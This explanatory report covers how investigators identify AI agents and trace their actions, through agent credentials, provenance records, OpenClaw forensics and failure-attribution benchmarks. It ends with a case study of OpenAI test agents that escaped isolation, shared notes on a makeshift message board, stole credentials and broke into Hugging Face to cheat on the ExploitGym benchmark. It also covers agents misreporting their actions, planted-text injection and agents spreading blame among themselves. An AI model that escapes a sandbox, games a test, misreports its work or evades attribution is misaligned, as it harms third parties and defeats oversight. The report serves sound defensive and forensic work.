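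The case for a separate identity is clearest when no user is involved. If a company's nightly stock-checking agent runs under an employee's account, the log attributes its work to that employee, who may not have been working at the time. If the employee leaves, the company must keep the account open or the agent will stop working. With its own identity, the agent can have fewer permissions than any employee, and the company can revoke its access without locking anyone out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) similarly argues for separate identities because an agent that borrows an identity also inherits its permissions. In the Alliance's survey with Aembit, only 18% of respondents said that an agent's access typically depended on the agent's own permissions.

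Using the user's identity has a different advantage, which is that the agent cannot do more than the user could. Suppose a junior accountant asks a finance agent to change a supplier's bank details, which she is not allowed to do. If the agent also works for the finance director, its own account may have that permission and the change will go through, which is the confused deputy problem again. If the agent uses the accountant's identity, the payment system will reject the change. Companies have already set employee permissions on many files and systems, and the agent inherits these limits without extra work.

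When an agent impersonates an accountant, the log is misleading because it attributes the agent's mistakes to the accountant. *AI Identity* argues that using OAuth unchanged for agents pushes developers towards either replaying a user's token or giving the agent a broad, permanent key, and that both destroy accountability.

A token that names both the agent and the user can combine the advantages. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues gives the token a separate field for each and requires the service to consider both when deciding whether to allow a request. A service could then allow only what both the agent and the user are permitted to do. The finance agent could change bank details when acting for the director but not for the accountant, and it could not read the director's personnel files for anyone. The log would also show both names.

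This arrangement works only if services read the agent's field. A service that ignores it treats the token as the user's. The user's name also reaches more systems, so Kasselman and colleagues ask developers to disclose no more personal information than each service needs. The user also has to consent, and one presentation at the July 2026 meeting of an IETF working group dealt with agents that need a user's files when the user cannot be reached. When an agent serves a whole team, it is unclear which user to name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues for the OpenID Foundation, has a section on agents with multiple users.

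When an identifiable person set the task, a token naming both that person and the agent gives investigators the most information and lets services apply the stricter of their two sets of limits. For scheduled work, it makes more sense for the agent to use its own identity, with its owner and approver listed in the register. Naming a user in a token does not prove that the user wanted a particular action, because planted text may have redirected the agent after the user consented.

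### Short runs, sub-agents, changed prompts and stale entries

Agents often come and go faster than organisations can register them. According to Carleton, employees create agents for chat channels, code repositories or projects, but usually have no authority to issue credentials for the services those agents will use. The hosting platform therefore holds one credential for all its agents, and the services cannot tell the agents apart.

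Carleton's draft would remove the separate registration step. An administrator configures a service once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent, containing the agent's permanent identifier, and the agent exchanges the statement for access. The service accepts agents that are new to it. In Carleton's sample, the statement expires after five minutes and has its own serial number. An agent may last for months and have many runs, so investigators would need the serial number and the platform's records to find the right run. They would also rely on the platform for every identification, and the service could not independently detect a statement signed for the wrong agent.

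Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do, but they have usually expired by the time anyone investigates. The organisation therefore has to keep a record of each credential after it expires, including which run received it.

Sub-agents that share credentials create another gap. At the July IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which a coordinating agent starts others and they all use its credentials, so every request appears to come from the coordinating agent. Another participant asked how the agents could share a credential if each request had to include proof of possession of a secret key, and a third noted that OAuth already has ways to prevent such sharing. The problem may therefore lie partly in how developers build these systems. A register can help by linking each sub-agent's run to the run that started it, as Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024, but only if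 each sub-agent also has its own credential. Otherwise, several runs in the register will match the same log entry.

When a developer edits an agent's system prompt, the organisation has to decide whether it is still the same agent. If the edited agent keeps its identifier and the register has no version field, investigators may test the new prompt to explain what the old one did. If every edit creates a new agent, the history is split across several identifiers, and a search for earlier incidents may miss most of them. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows more generally that a version number which changes with every edit can lead a record system to treat records as separate when its own rules define them as one thing. This can happen even when every record is correct and ordinary consistency checks pass. The practical solution is to keep a permanent agent identifier and a separate version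 field, and to state in advance which changes make a new agent.

A register also goes out of date when people leave, projects end or someone forgets to add an agent. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance announced survey results showing that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they had not known about. The survey also found gaps in how organisations retire agents. The press release lists a contact for Token Security, a company that sells identity security. In January the Alliance reported that 78% of organisations in another survey, commissioned by the identity company Oasis Security, lacked policies for creating AI identities (*79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities*, 2026). Both companies have an interest in the problem looking large, but the figures are consistent with Baron's finding that a third of respondents did not know how often their organisations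 replaced agents' credentials.

Removing an agent from the register does not remove its access elsewhere. Carleton notes that a platform cannot yet signal to a service that an agent is permanently retired. The platform can only stop signing new statements and wait for existing access to expire. To keep abandoned agents from remaining active, Microsoft has a workflow that transfers responsibility for an agent when its sponsor leaves or changes jobs. It is also testing policies that require owners to reconfirm their agents periodically and that flag inactive ones, according to Entra Diff's *Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

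### Agent identities at Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud now treats agents as a type of account separate from both people and ordinary service accounts. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* explains that separate workloads do not share an agent's identity by default, and that developers cannot create long-lived keys for it. Google ties each access token to the agent's own certificate, so a stolen token does not work on its own. When an agent acts for a user, the audit log records both the agent and the user.

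The identifier gives the deployed agent's location in Google's cloud. A sample in Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* contains the project and region, followed by the name "my-test-agent". The identifier does not specify which run of the agent acted, so it is equivalent to having one credential per agent in the retailer example, which leaves both of agent 4's runs under suspicion.

Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes an alert that appears when an agent gives someone a sensitive role, in the sample one that administers stored secrets. The alert includes the agent's identifier, the address the request came from, the role, the person who received it and a link to the log entry. An investigator can use these to find the agent and undo the grant, but needs other records to learn which run made the request and why. For agents that still use service accounts, Google suggests deleting a compromised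 account and warns that everything else using the account will lose access, as the retailer's ten agents would.

Microsoft's equivalent is Entra Agent ID. Its documentation described it as generally available by May 2026, according to Entra Diff's *Service Dependencies* (2026). Agents on other companies' platforms, including Amazon's Bedrock, can also use it. Each agent identity has its own permissions but no credential of its own. A template called a blueprint holds the credential and obtains tokens for all the agents created from it.

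This gives investigators a separate name for each agent but doesn't fully separate the agents. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that someone who compromises a blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity under it. If the retailer's ten agents came from one blueprint, the log would list them separately, but someone who stole the blueprint's credentials might be able to act as any of them. Disabling the blueprint would also affect all ten, and Entra Diff reports that disabling a blueprint globally can stop related agents in other organisations.

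Investigators also have to do some piecing together of Microsoft's logs. An agent's sign-ins may be spread across four types of log, though Microsoft has added a field that identifies agents and lets investigators filter for them. The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach data such as email and files, list an agent only as an application, or as a user if it has a user account. Microsoft tells investigators to compare these entries with the sign-in logs to find out whether an agent was involved.

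### Standards at NIST, the IETF and the OpenID Foundation

A company can use these products within its own systems, but an agent that moves between companies needs identifiers and tokens that all of them accept. Work on common standards is at an early stage.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues at NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February 2026. It outlines a possible project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control their access (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps. NIST also began a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on February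 17, which will include research on agent identity, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS.

In a more detailed IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, argue that an agent is a workload, so existing standards for workloads and OAuth can cover most of what it needs. Each agent would have exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials that prove the identifier belongs to it. They reject permanent API keys because such keys do not identify who is using them. They also say the language model must never see the credentials, so that planted text cannot trick it into revealing them. If an operator follows this rule, investigators have one less route to consider when a credential leaks.

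At a June meeting of the IETF's working group on workload identity, Yaron Sheffer supported taking up the subject but thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards" and did not make clear how they fit together (*WIMSE Interim*, 2026). At the July meeting, other participants objected that the draft blurred the definitions of agent and workload, and one doubted that all agents were workloads. The disagreement matters for investigators because workload standards identify running software. An agent with only a name and a password might not fit them, and its operator would need another way to identify it.

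The working group had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft by September 9, according to the IETF's status page. The text can still change before it becomes a standard. Other proposals address parts of the problem that the draft leaves open. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), for example, would combine evidence of the user's consent with delegation through several agents, which would help investigators trace a permission back to the person who gave it.

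The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published its white paper on agent identity in October 2025 and sent NIST a response on agent security in March 2026 (OpenID Foundation, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). The community group behind this work identifies gaps for others to fill and will not draft formal standards (Biometric Update, *OpenID forms group to address silos between AI and identity communities*). One gap it listed was how an agent should identify itself to a server outside its organisation.

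## Records of what led an agent to act, 2025 to 2026

In the retailer example, giving each run its own credential led investigators to the run that altered 400 customer records, but they still would not know what led the run to alter them. An employee may have asked for the changes, or the run may have copied figures from a faulty spreadsheet, followed instructions planted in a customer's email, or taken the task from another agent. The register and the credential log would look the same in all four cases, so investigators need a lineage record to tell them apart.

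### A common model of provenance

W3C, which sets web standards, published a general model for such records long before AI agents were common. Its *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of a thing in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or one version of a database record. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. The retailer's AI agent and the employee who set its task are both agents in this sense.

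Suppose the run copied its figures from a supplier's spreadsheet. PROV would express the history through relations like these:

| PROV relation | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|
| Usage | The run read the spreadsheet |
| Generation | The run produced the altered records |
| Derivation | The altered records came from the spreadsheet |
| Association | Agent 4 bore responsibility for the run |
| Delegation | Agent 4 acted on behalf of the employee |

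Derivation is the relation investigators most want and the hardest to establish. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Derivation therefore requires a chain of usage and generation, but such a chain is not enough to establish it, and PROV does not specify how to determine whether one thing influenced another. Investigators who have only usage and generation records face dependency explosion again.

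Under PROV's definition of delegation, whoever delegates work keeps some responsibility for the outcome. W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page because a university department asked for it. Which student published the page may not matter, but the department's instruction may matter a great deal.

### Tracing one action through PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this model to AI agents. It adds types for an agent's tool executions, its calls to an AI model, the prompts and responses, and the AI model's name and settings. Its example comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, where researchers are developing an automated process for a metal 3D printer. Sensors collect data as the printer builds each layer. A physics model predicts the results of several possible settings for the next layer, another program scores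 them, and an agent asks GPT-4o to choose. Each choice informs the next, so an error can spread through thousands of layers.

Suppose the agent's decision for layer 2 looks wrong. An investigator could trace it back like this:

1. The decision leads to the tool execution that produced it, and to the agent responsible.
2. The tool execution leads to the model call, with the exact prompt and response.
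3. It also leads to the other inputs, which are the scores, the physics model's predictions and the decision for layer 1.
4. The scores and predictions lead to the sensor data for layer 2 and the settings that a scientist entered at the start.

If the sensor data were wrong, the agent may have chosen sensibly from bad information. If the data and scores were right but the response picked a poor option, the problem lies in the model's answer. If the decision for layer 1 looked odd, the investigator would go back another layer. The investigator can also follow the same graph forward to find the later layers that a bad decision affected.

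To capture all this, developers mark each tool in their code and send model calls through a wrapper that saves the prompt, response and settings. Any tool they forget to mark is missing from the graph. Souza and colleagues demonstrated the searches on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between sensors and simulation was unfinished, and they did not measure how often such searches find the right cause. Their implementation stores only an ID and a name for the agent, although the underlying data model can also hold the versions of the agent's model and tools.

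W3C's warning about paint also applies here. The graph can show that the prompt for layer 2 contained the decision for layer 1, but not that including it changed the response.

### What investigators can recover from OpenClaw

Souza and colleagues set up their recording in advance, but after many incidents investigators will have only what the agent's software happened to leave on disk. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, leaves there. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands, control a browser and send emails. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, performed a series of actions and saved a copy of the disk after each one. They then compared successive copies to see which files each action had created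 or changed.

Nearly all the evidence was in one hidden folder, apart from the runtime logs:

| Record | Contents | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results | They include only the reasoning that the model's provider returns |
| Configuration file and its backups | The model, permissions and messaging channels | The backups give only approximate settings for a given moment |
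| Memory files | Notes the agent saved and facts about the user | The user can edit them without leaving an entry in the transcript |
| Scheduled tasks and their run histories | Work that starts without a new request | Some of these runs have their own transcripts, which investigators must find |
| List of sub-agent runs | Which sub-agents started, when and for what task | OpenClaw may remove entries after about an hour, or sooner |
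| Runtime logs | Events such as the start and end of tool calls | OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours |

OpenClaw deletes old logs when its logging system starts up, so an investigator who restarts the program before copying them may destroy evidence. Deleted conversations last longer because OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the list of sessions.

The transcripts let investigators connect a request to an action. Each tool call has an identifier, which is repeated in the entry for its result. An investigator can trace a result back to the call, then to any reasoning before it, and then to the user's message. A message from Telegram includes the sender's name and user ID, and the time. The runtime logs use the same identifiers for tool calls and add one for the run. If a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have tampered with the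 transcript.

When OpenClaw's main agent gives a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the task as a message from the user. To avoid blaming the user for it, an investigator has to look in the main agent's transcript for the call that started the sub-agent.

Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four classes by where they came from. For example, a user might write, "Delete the invoices in this folder and tidy up my old files."

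| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructed | The agent deletes the invoices |
| Interpreted | The agent decides that "old" means more than two years old and deletes those files |
| Self-initiated | The agent also cancels a subscription it saw mentioned in one of the files |
| Indeterminate | A file disappears, but the remaining records do not connect its deletion to a request or to the agent's own plan |

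They describe these classes as points on a spectrum and treat the choice between them as a matter of interpretation. For example, a scheduled task that runs at 3 a.m. has no user message just before it, but the user may have asked for it a month earlier. Investigators would need to look for the message that created the schedule before calling the action self-initiated.

The largest gap is the model's context. OpenClaw does not store the complete text that the model received at each step, and the memory files that contributed to it may have changed since. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces earlier text with a summary. The record of the model's reasoning is incomplete too, because companies such as Anthropic and Google return only summaries of it for their leading models.

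Running the request again does not fill these gaps, because the same request can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of tasks that the agent checks periodically, even though they kept conditions as similar as they could. Configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs.

Gruber and Hilgert examined one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic. Other agent software may leave much less evidence. An earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents, recovered no structured record of tool calls. Gruber and Hilgert say this is partly because AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging and partly because the earlier researchers did not look for that kind of evidence.

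### Records the agent writes and records made outside it

An OpenClaw transcript contains both sentences the model wrote and entries the surrounding software made. If the model wrote "I searched the Montreal region", the transcript proves that it wrote this, but the software's entry for the search is better evidence of where it searched. A record that the agent has no permission to change is better still.

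Vispute and Kadam (2026), who work at Oracle's cloud business, proposed in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* keeping both kinds of record and comparing them. Their example is an agent that investigates database failures. At each step, the agent writes down why it is about to act, what it concluded from the result and how that changes its plan. The record also lists who delegated authority to the agent and what it may access.

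Vispute and Kadam want the agent's reasons recorded because tool calls alone can be ambiguous. Suppose two runs both check whether a database is accepting connections, one because it is working through every part of the system in order and the other because it has recognised an error code. Their logs are identical at that point, but the runs would probably behave differently on the next incident. Vispute and Kadam accept that an agent may invent a tidy reason after the fact or write something plausible but empty, but they argue that the notes are still useful, as doctors' case notes are.

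Three other programs record what the agent does without relying on the agent's own description. One runs between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. Another logs each command before it runs, and the third records changes to files. All three write to a folder that the agent can read but not alter.

After the session, a program called the reconciler compares the two sets of records. Here is an invented example with five tool calls:

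| Call | Agent's record | Independent record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checked the network address | The same | Match |
| 2 | Searched the Montreal region | Searched the Ashburn region | Wrong input |
| 3 | Read the system log | None | Possible fabrication |
| 4 | None | Deleted a temporary file | Hidden action |
| 5 | Restarted the database | The same | Match |

The reconciler would turn these findings into a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam encountered errors like the mix-up between Montreal and Ashburn in a running deployment. But they report no fidelity scores, so they don't estimate how often agents misreport their actions.

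They calculated only one result, an estimate of storage. For a hypothetical ten-step investigation, they estimated that their records would take 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 for a common method that saves the agent's whole state at every step. Their remaining plans were to measure storage on 100 real investigations, score agents with the reconciler, ask experts to rate the stated reasons for 50 steps, and replay 50 incidents with a different prompt.

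Even a perfect fidelity score would apply only to an agent's actions. The reconciler can detect when an agent says it will rule out a network fault and then runs no network check, but it cannot confirm why the agent ran a check. Sardianos and colleagues are stricter about such statements in HANSARD, their design for investigating groups of agents, where investigators may not use an agent's explanation of itself as a link in the chain of causes.

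### Finding the responsible agent in a group

When agents work together, one agent's error can appear in another's output. Suppose a research agent misreads a price, a second agent multiplies it correctly, and a third puts the wrong total in a report. Correcting the third agent would not fix the problem.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to automate finding the agent and step that caused a failure. They call an error decisive if correcting that one action, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, they pick the earliest. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The highest accuracy achieved automatically was 53.5%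 for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step at which it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can be right about the agent but wrong about the step, because the same agent may act many times. Knowing the agent may be enough for an incident responder to decide whose access to suspend, but finding out what went wrong requires knowing the step.

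Scores have risen a great deal since then, but mostly on failures that researchers created. According to *ReCast* (2026), the larger Who&When Pro benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know exactly where each failure began. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It identified the exact step where the failure began in 90.86% of Who&When Pro's 6,257 text-only failures. On 218 failures that agents had produced themselves, from the TraceElephant benchmark, its accuracy was 27.06%, compared with 18.81% for the better of the two rival trained methods.

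Part of this gap comes from the length of the runs. Dividing steps by failures gives about 6 candidate steps per run in the first set and 27 in the second, so guessing correctly is much harder in the second. The inserted errors may also be easier to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help reveal the answer. On another benchmark, AFTraj, it found that a simple program reading one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 only because it did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones. The 27% is therefore a better guide to what an investigator could expect after a real incident, though it too comes from failed tasks, not break-ins.

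Runs can also be much longer than these. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested their method, *CoLFA*, partly on 1,140 failed runs that averaged 156 steps. In such runs, the instructions for a piece of work, the work itself and its later use may be far apart and belong to different agents. CoLFA works backwards from the final result, following handoffs between agents and recurring numbers or names. It beat the most accurate earlier method in each of its four main tests, but only by 1.84% to 3.26%. The larger benefit was that it used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than those methods.

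Better records may help more than better ways of reading them. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites TraceElephant's finding that attribution improved by up to 76.5% when the records included the agents' inputs and context as well as their outputs.

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, October 2026) compared the records that three agent communication systems keep by default with records that link events across agents. In one finance task, a coordinating agent needs to find out whether a batch of payments has been approved. A malicious service changes its description so that the coordinator will choose it as the source, and a payment agent may then rely on its answer.

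Liu and colleagues built 975 pairs of tasks, each with a benign and a malicious version, and ran them with three language models. To test attribution, they took runs in which the attack had caused harm and prepared two views of each. One contained only the system's native records, while the other also showed which participant the agents had chosen, what reached whom, which agent relied on it and what happened as a result. The same model, given the same prompt, then tried to name the culprit from each view, so any difference in the scores came from the records.

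The answers were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of the agents the model named that were responsible) with recall (the share of the responsible agents that the model named). If one agent was responsible and the model names it along with one that was not, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/3.

| System | Native records | With links across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | 20.0% | 100.0% |
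| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Bot Coordination Service (BCS) | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP scored zero because its native records, which cover identity, authentication and whether each call succeeded, do not connect a response to the agent that relied on it. BCS scored highest because a central coordinator records who took part and where messages went. Its native records still scored only 11.1% when the attack concerned a participant's identity, because they did not show how that participant was chosen for its role.

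The 95.5% is probably close to an upper limit, because the researchers' own trusted software collected the extra records and the attacker was always a legitimate participant using normal functions. Liu and colleagues excluded stolen credentials, compromised machines and agents that conspire with each other, any of which could make the records incomplete or false.

### When no single agent made the difference

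Investigators sometimes know what every agent did but still cannot identify one whose action was decisive. Sardianos and colleagues fear that agents could exploit this through "attribution laundering", in which they spread a harmful act among themselves so that removing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Suppose a company requires two approvals for a payment, and three agents, A, B and C, all approve a fraudulent one. If any one of them had refused, the payment would still have gone through with the other two approvals. Testing each agent by whether the harm would have happened without that agent's approval therefore clears all three.

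HANSARD's background section describes a measure by Chockler and Halpern that avoids this result. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's own choice became decisive. If B had refused, the payment would have needed both A and C, so A's choice would have decided the outcome. One change is enough, so k is 1 and A's responsibility is 1/2. B and C also get 1/2. The three figures add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of the blame.

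HANSARD does not use this measure in its analysis because it adopts a later definition of causation, under which investigators may hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. They may not suppose that B refused when it in fact approved, so there are no changes to count for k. Sardianos and colleagues report two other figures.

One figure is the number of agents whose inaction investigators had to hold fixed to expose a cause. For example, agent A might leak a file that agent B was ready to leak if A did not, so removing A from a replay of the incident would not prevent the leak. If investigators hold B to what it really did, which was nothing, removing A does prevent the leak. A is then a cause, and the figure is 1 because investigators held only B's inaction fixed.

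The other, the synergy residual, compares the effect of removing all the agents with the effects of removing them one at a time. If v is the reduction in the probability of harm, the formula is

```
residual = (v of removing all - sum of v for each agent alone) / v of removing all
```

The table applies both this formula and Chockler and Halpern's measure to three versions of the payment. In each version, all three agents approved the payment, and removing all three would certainly have stopped it.

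| Approvals the payment needs | Responsibility of A, B and C | Effect of removing A, B or C alone | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | (1 − 0)/1 = 1 |
| Only A's | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | (1 − 1)/1 = 0 |
| All three | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | (1 − 3)/1 = −2 |

A residual near 1 means that the combination of agents caused the harm and no single agent was decisive. It does not prove that the agents planned this, because engineers often install redundant agents for reliability, and Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that such systems would also have a residual near 1.

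Calculating these effects requires replaying the incident many times with agents removed, using the recorded model version, settings and tool responses. If a provider has since updated its model without notice, a valid replay may be impossible, and Sardianos and colleagues would then make no claim about causes. They also cite a study with human participants in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments, and they leave the final judgment of responsibility to people.

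### Why an unaltered record can still be wrong

All these methods depend on records that someone may have reason to change. A hash chain makes changes detectable, because even a small change to an entry gives it a different hash, or fingerprint. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
hash 1 = H(entry 1)
hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)
hash 3 = H(entry 3 + hash 2)
```

If someone edits entry 2, hash 2 no longer matches it. Replacing hash 2 makes hash 3 wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the operator also needs to put the latest hash somewhere that person cannot alter. Append-only storage works because it accepts new entries but lets no one change or delete old ones. HANSARD would continuously publish hashes to a log of this kind.

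The chain protects only what reached the log. If the recording software never logged a tool call, the chain is still valid without it. HANSARD therefore numbers the entries on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If the log goes from entry 42 to entry 44, investigators know that one is missing, though not what it contained. An action through an unmonitored channel would never receive a number, so its absence would leave no gap.

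A hash chain also preserves false entries along with true ones. If the agent in the reconciler example writes that it searched Montreal when its search went to Ashburn, the chain can prove only that nobody has edited the entry since. A dishonest recorder can invent an entry before computing its hash. Records can also mislead when every entry is true, as in the version-number problem that Case described.

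A record kept by someone else can expose some of these problems. If an agent's operator has no entry for a request that another company's server received, at least one of the two logs is wrong or incomplete. Under HANSARD's standards of evidence, a sealed log from one recorder can support a description of what was recorded. A claim about causes also needs replays, and naming the person or organisation behind an agent needs independent recorders in separate organisations as well.

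Each organisation would publish its hashes and disclose the contents only under legal process. It could keep the hashes for years even if it deleted the contents after six months, as the EU's AI Act may allow. The organisations would have to agree on this before an incident, since no one can add an independent recorder afterwards. Sardianos and colleagues have designed HANSARD but not built it, and they do not know whether operators could afford to run it at full scale.

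## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face knew in detail what an intruder had done on its systems, and OpenAI had the transcripts of the runs that caused the intrusion. For four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, neither company knew that the two sets of records described the same events. They had to compare their records after the incident, whereas HANSARD proposes that separate organisations agree beforehand on how to do so.

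The runs were part of an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they exploited software flaws to get out, exchanged notes on an improvised message board, and entered Hugging Face's systems looking for ways to cheat on the test.

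### What each company could see

Much of Hugging Face's evidence came from outside its own network. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of a later timeline, in which Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Its staff had recovered logs that the agents left on an outside machine and matched them to the company's platform logs. The agents had broken into that machine, which a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was renting, and used it as a base.

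These records detailed the intruder's actions but contained little about its identity. Anyone who traced the connections back would have reached Modal's customer. The agents also used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and later credentials belonging to Hugging Face's own software. Hugging Face's access logs therefore probably named uninvolved users and its own service accounts, though neither company has published the entries. The activity came from a developer testing its own models with some safeguards switched off, but on July 16 Hugging Face thought the model might be a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

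Hugging Face may also have had a more direct clue. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots because they were contacting it from an OpenAI server. It is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face noticed. OpenAI was a customer, so traffic from its servers would not have looked strange.

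OpenAI, by contrast, had transcripts of the agents' reasoning and tool calls, including their plans for Hugging Face, but was not checking them for this kind of behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but did not run them on these evaluations.

### How the two investigations met

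OpenAI, which operated the agents that carried out the intrusion, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, dates this contact to July 17. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

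The discovery began at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related calls from roles associated with Artifactory, the server from which its agents downloaded software packages. The alert gave no indication that Hugging Face was involved. Agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure that day, and some of them used another unreleased model, which had found keys and code left behind by earlier runs. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face compromise.

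Responders linked the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs. They also found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They analysed that file and identified a single Organization 1 account where the agents had been keeping material for their attacks.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from this account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, and that its own investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably involved. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the intrusion.

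### What each match proved

None of the matches was conclusive alone. The alternative explanations in this table are inferences from the published facts.

| Match | What it showed alone | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files | Someone using the Organization 1 account had obtained them | Some Hugging Face tokens were already public, and having a token does not prove using it |
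| Two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | Both companies were dealing with the same stolen credentials | Two intruders had found the same tokens |
| OpenAI's hostname in Hugging Face's evidence | The intrusion had some connection with OpenAI's server | An outsider had taken over the server or planted its name |
| The same Organization 1 account in both investigations | Both sets of activity involved the same storage account | The account's credential had leaked publicly, so strangers could have shared it |

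The strength of the credential match as evidence depends on where the two credentials came from. On July 10 an agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset, where another attacker could also have found them. Credentials taken from inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much stronger evidence, because fewer people could have had them. OpenAI does not say which source they came from, and says the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

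The matches also overlap. The credentials were in the Organization 1 account, so anyone else with access to its files could have taken them. That would explain three of the four matches without involving OpenAI's agents in the intrusion. The hostname is harder to explain this way, although a file in the account could have contained it.

By far the simplest explanation for the matches was a single incident that passed through OpenAI's systems. The matches did not rule out an outsider who had taken over OpenAI's server and attacked Hugging Face from there. To rule that out, investigators needed the transcripts, which show the runs finding, sharing and using the credentials. OpenAI has not said which transcripts its staff checked before notifying Hugging Face.

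The two companies had no common identifier for a run or a request, so the connection depended on OpenAI's responders preserving the files before removing them from public view and then telling the owner of the credentials. It also depended on Hugging Face knowing which credentials it had replaced and why. If OpenAI had only deleted the files, the companies might have taken much longer to find the link.

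### One credential for many runs

After investigators knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, they still had to determine which runs had done what. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks that its test environment's controls were meant to address. But many workloads in that environment shared one Artifactory credential by design, as the retailer's ten agents shared one key.

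OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on July 5 and 6, before the attack on Hugging Face. This probably did little for attribution, because the server still accepted some requests without a credential. Agents used such requests to set up a new message board on July 8, so logs that had previously recorded the same name for every agent would have recorded no name for these requests. Each run had its own container (a separate computing environment), so network addresses might have helped with attribution, but OpenAI does not say whether they did.

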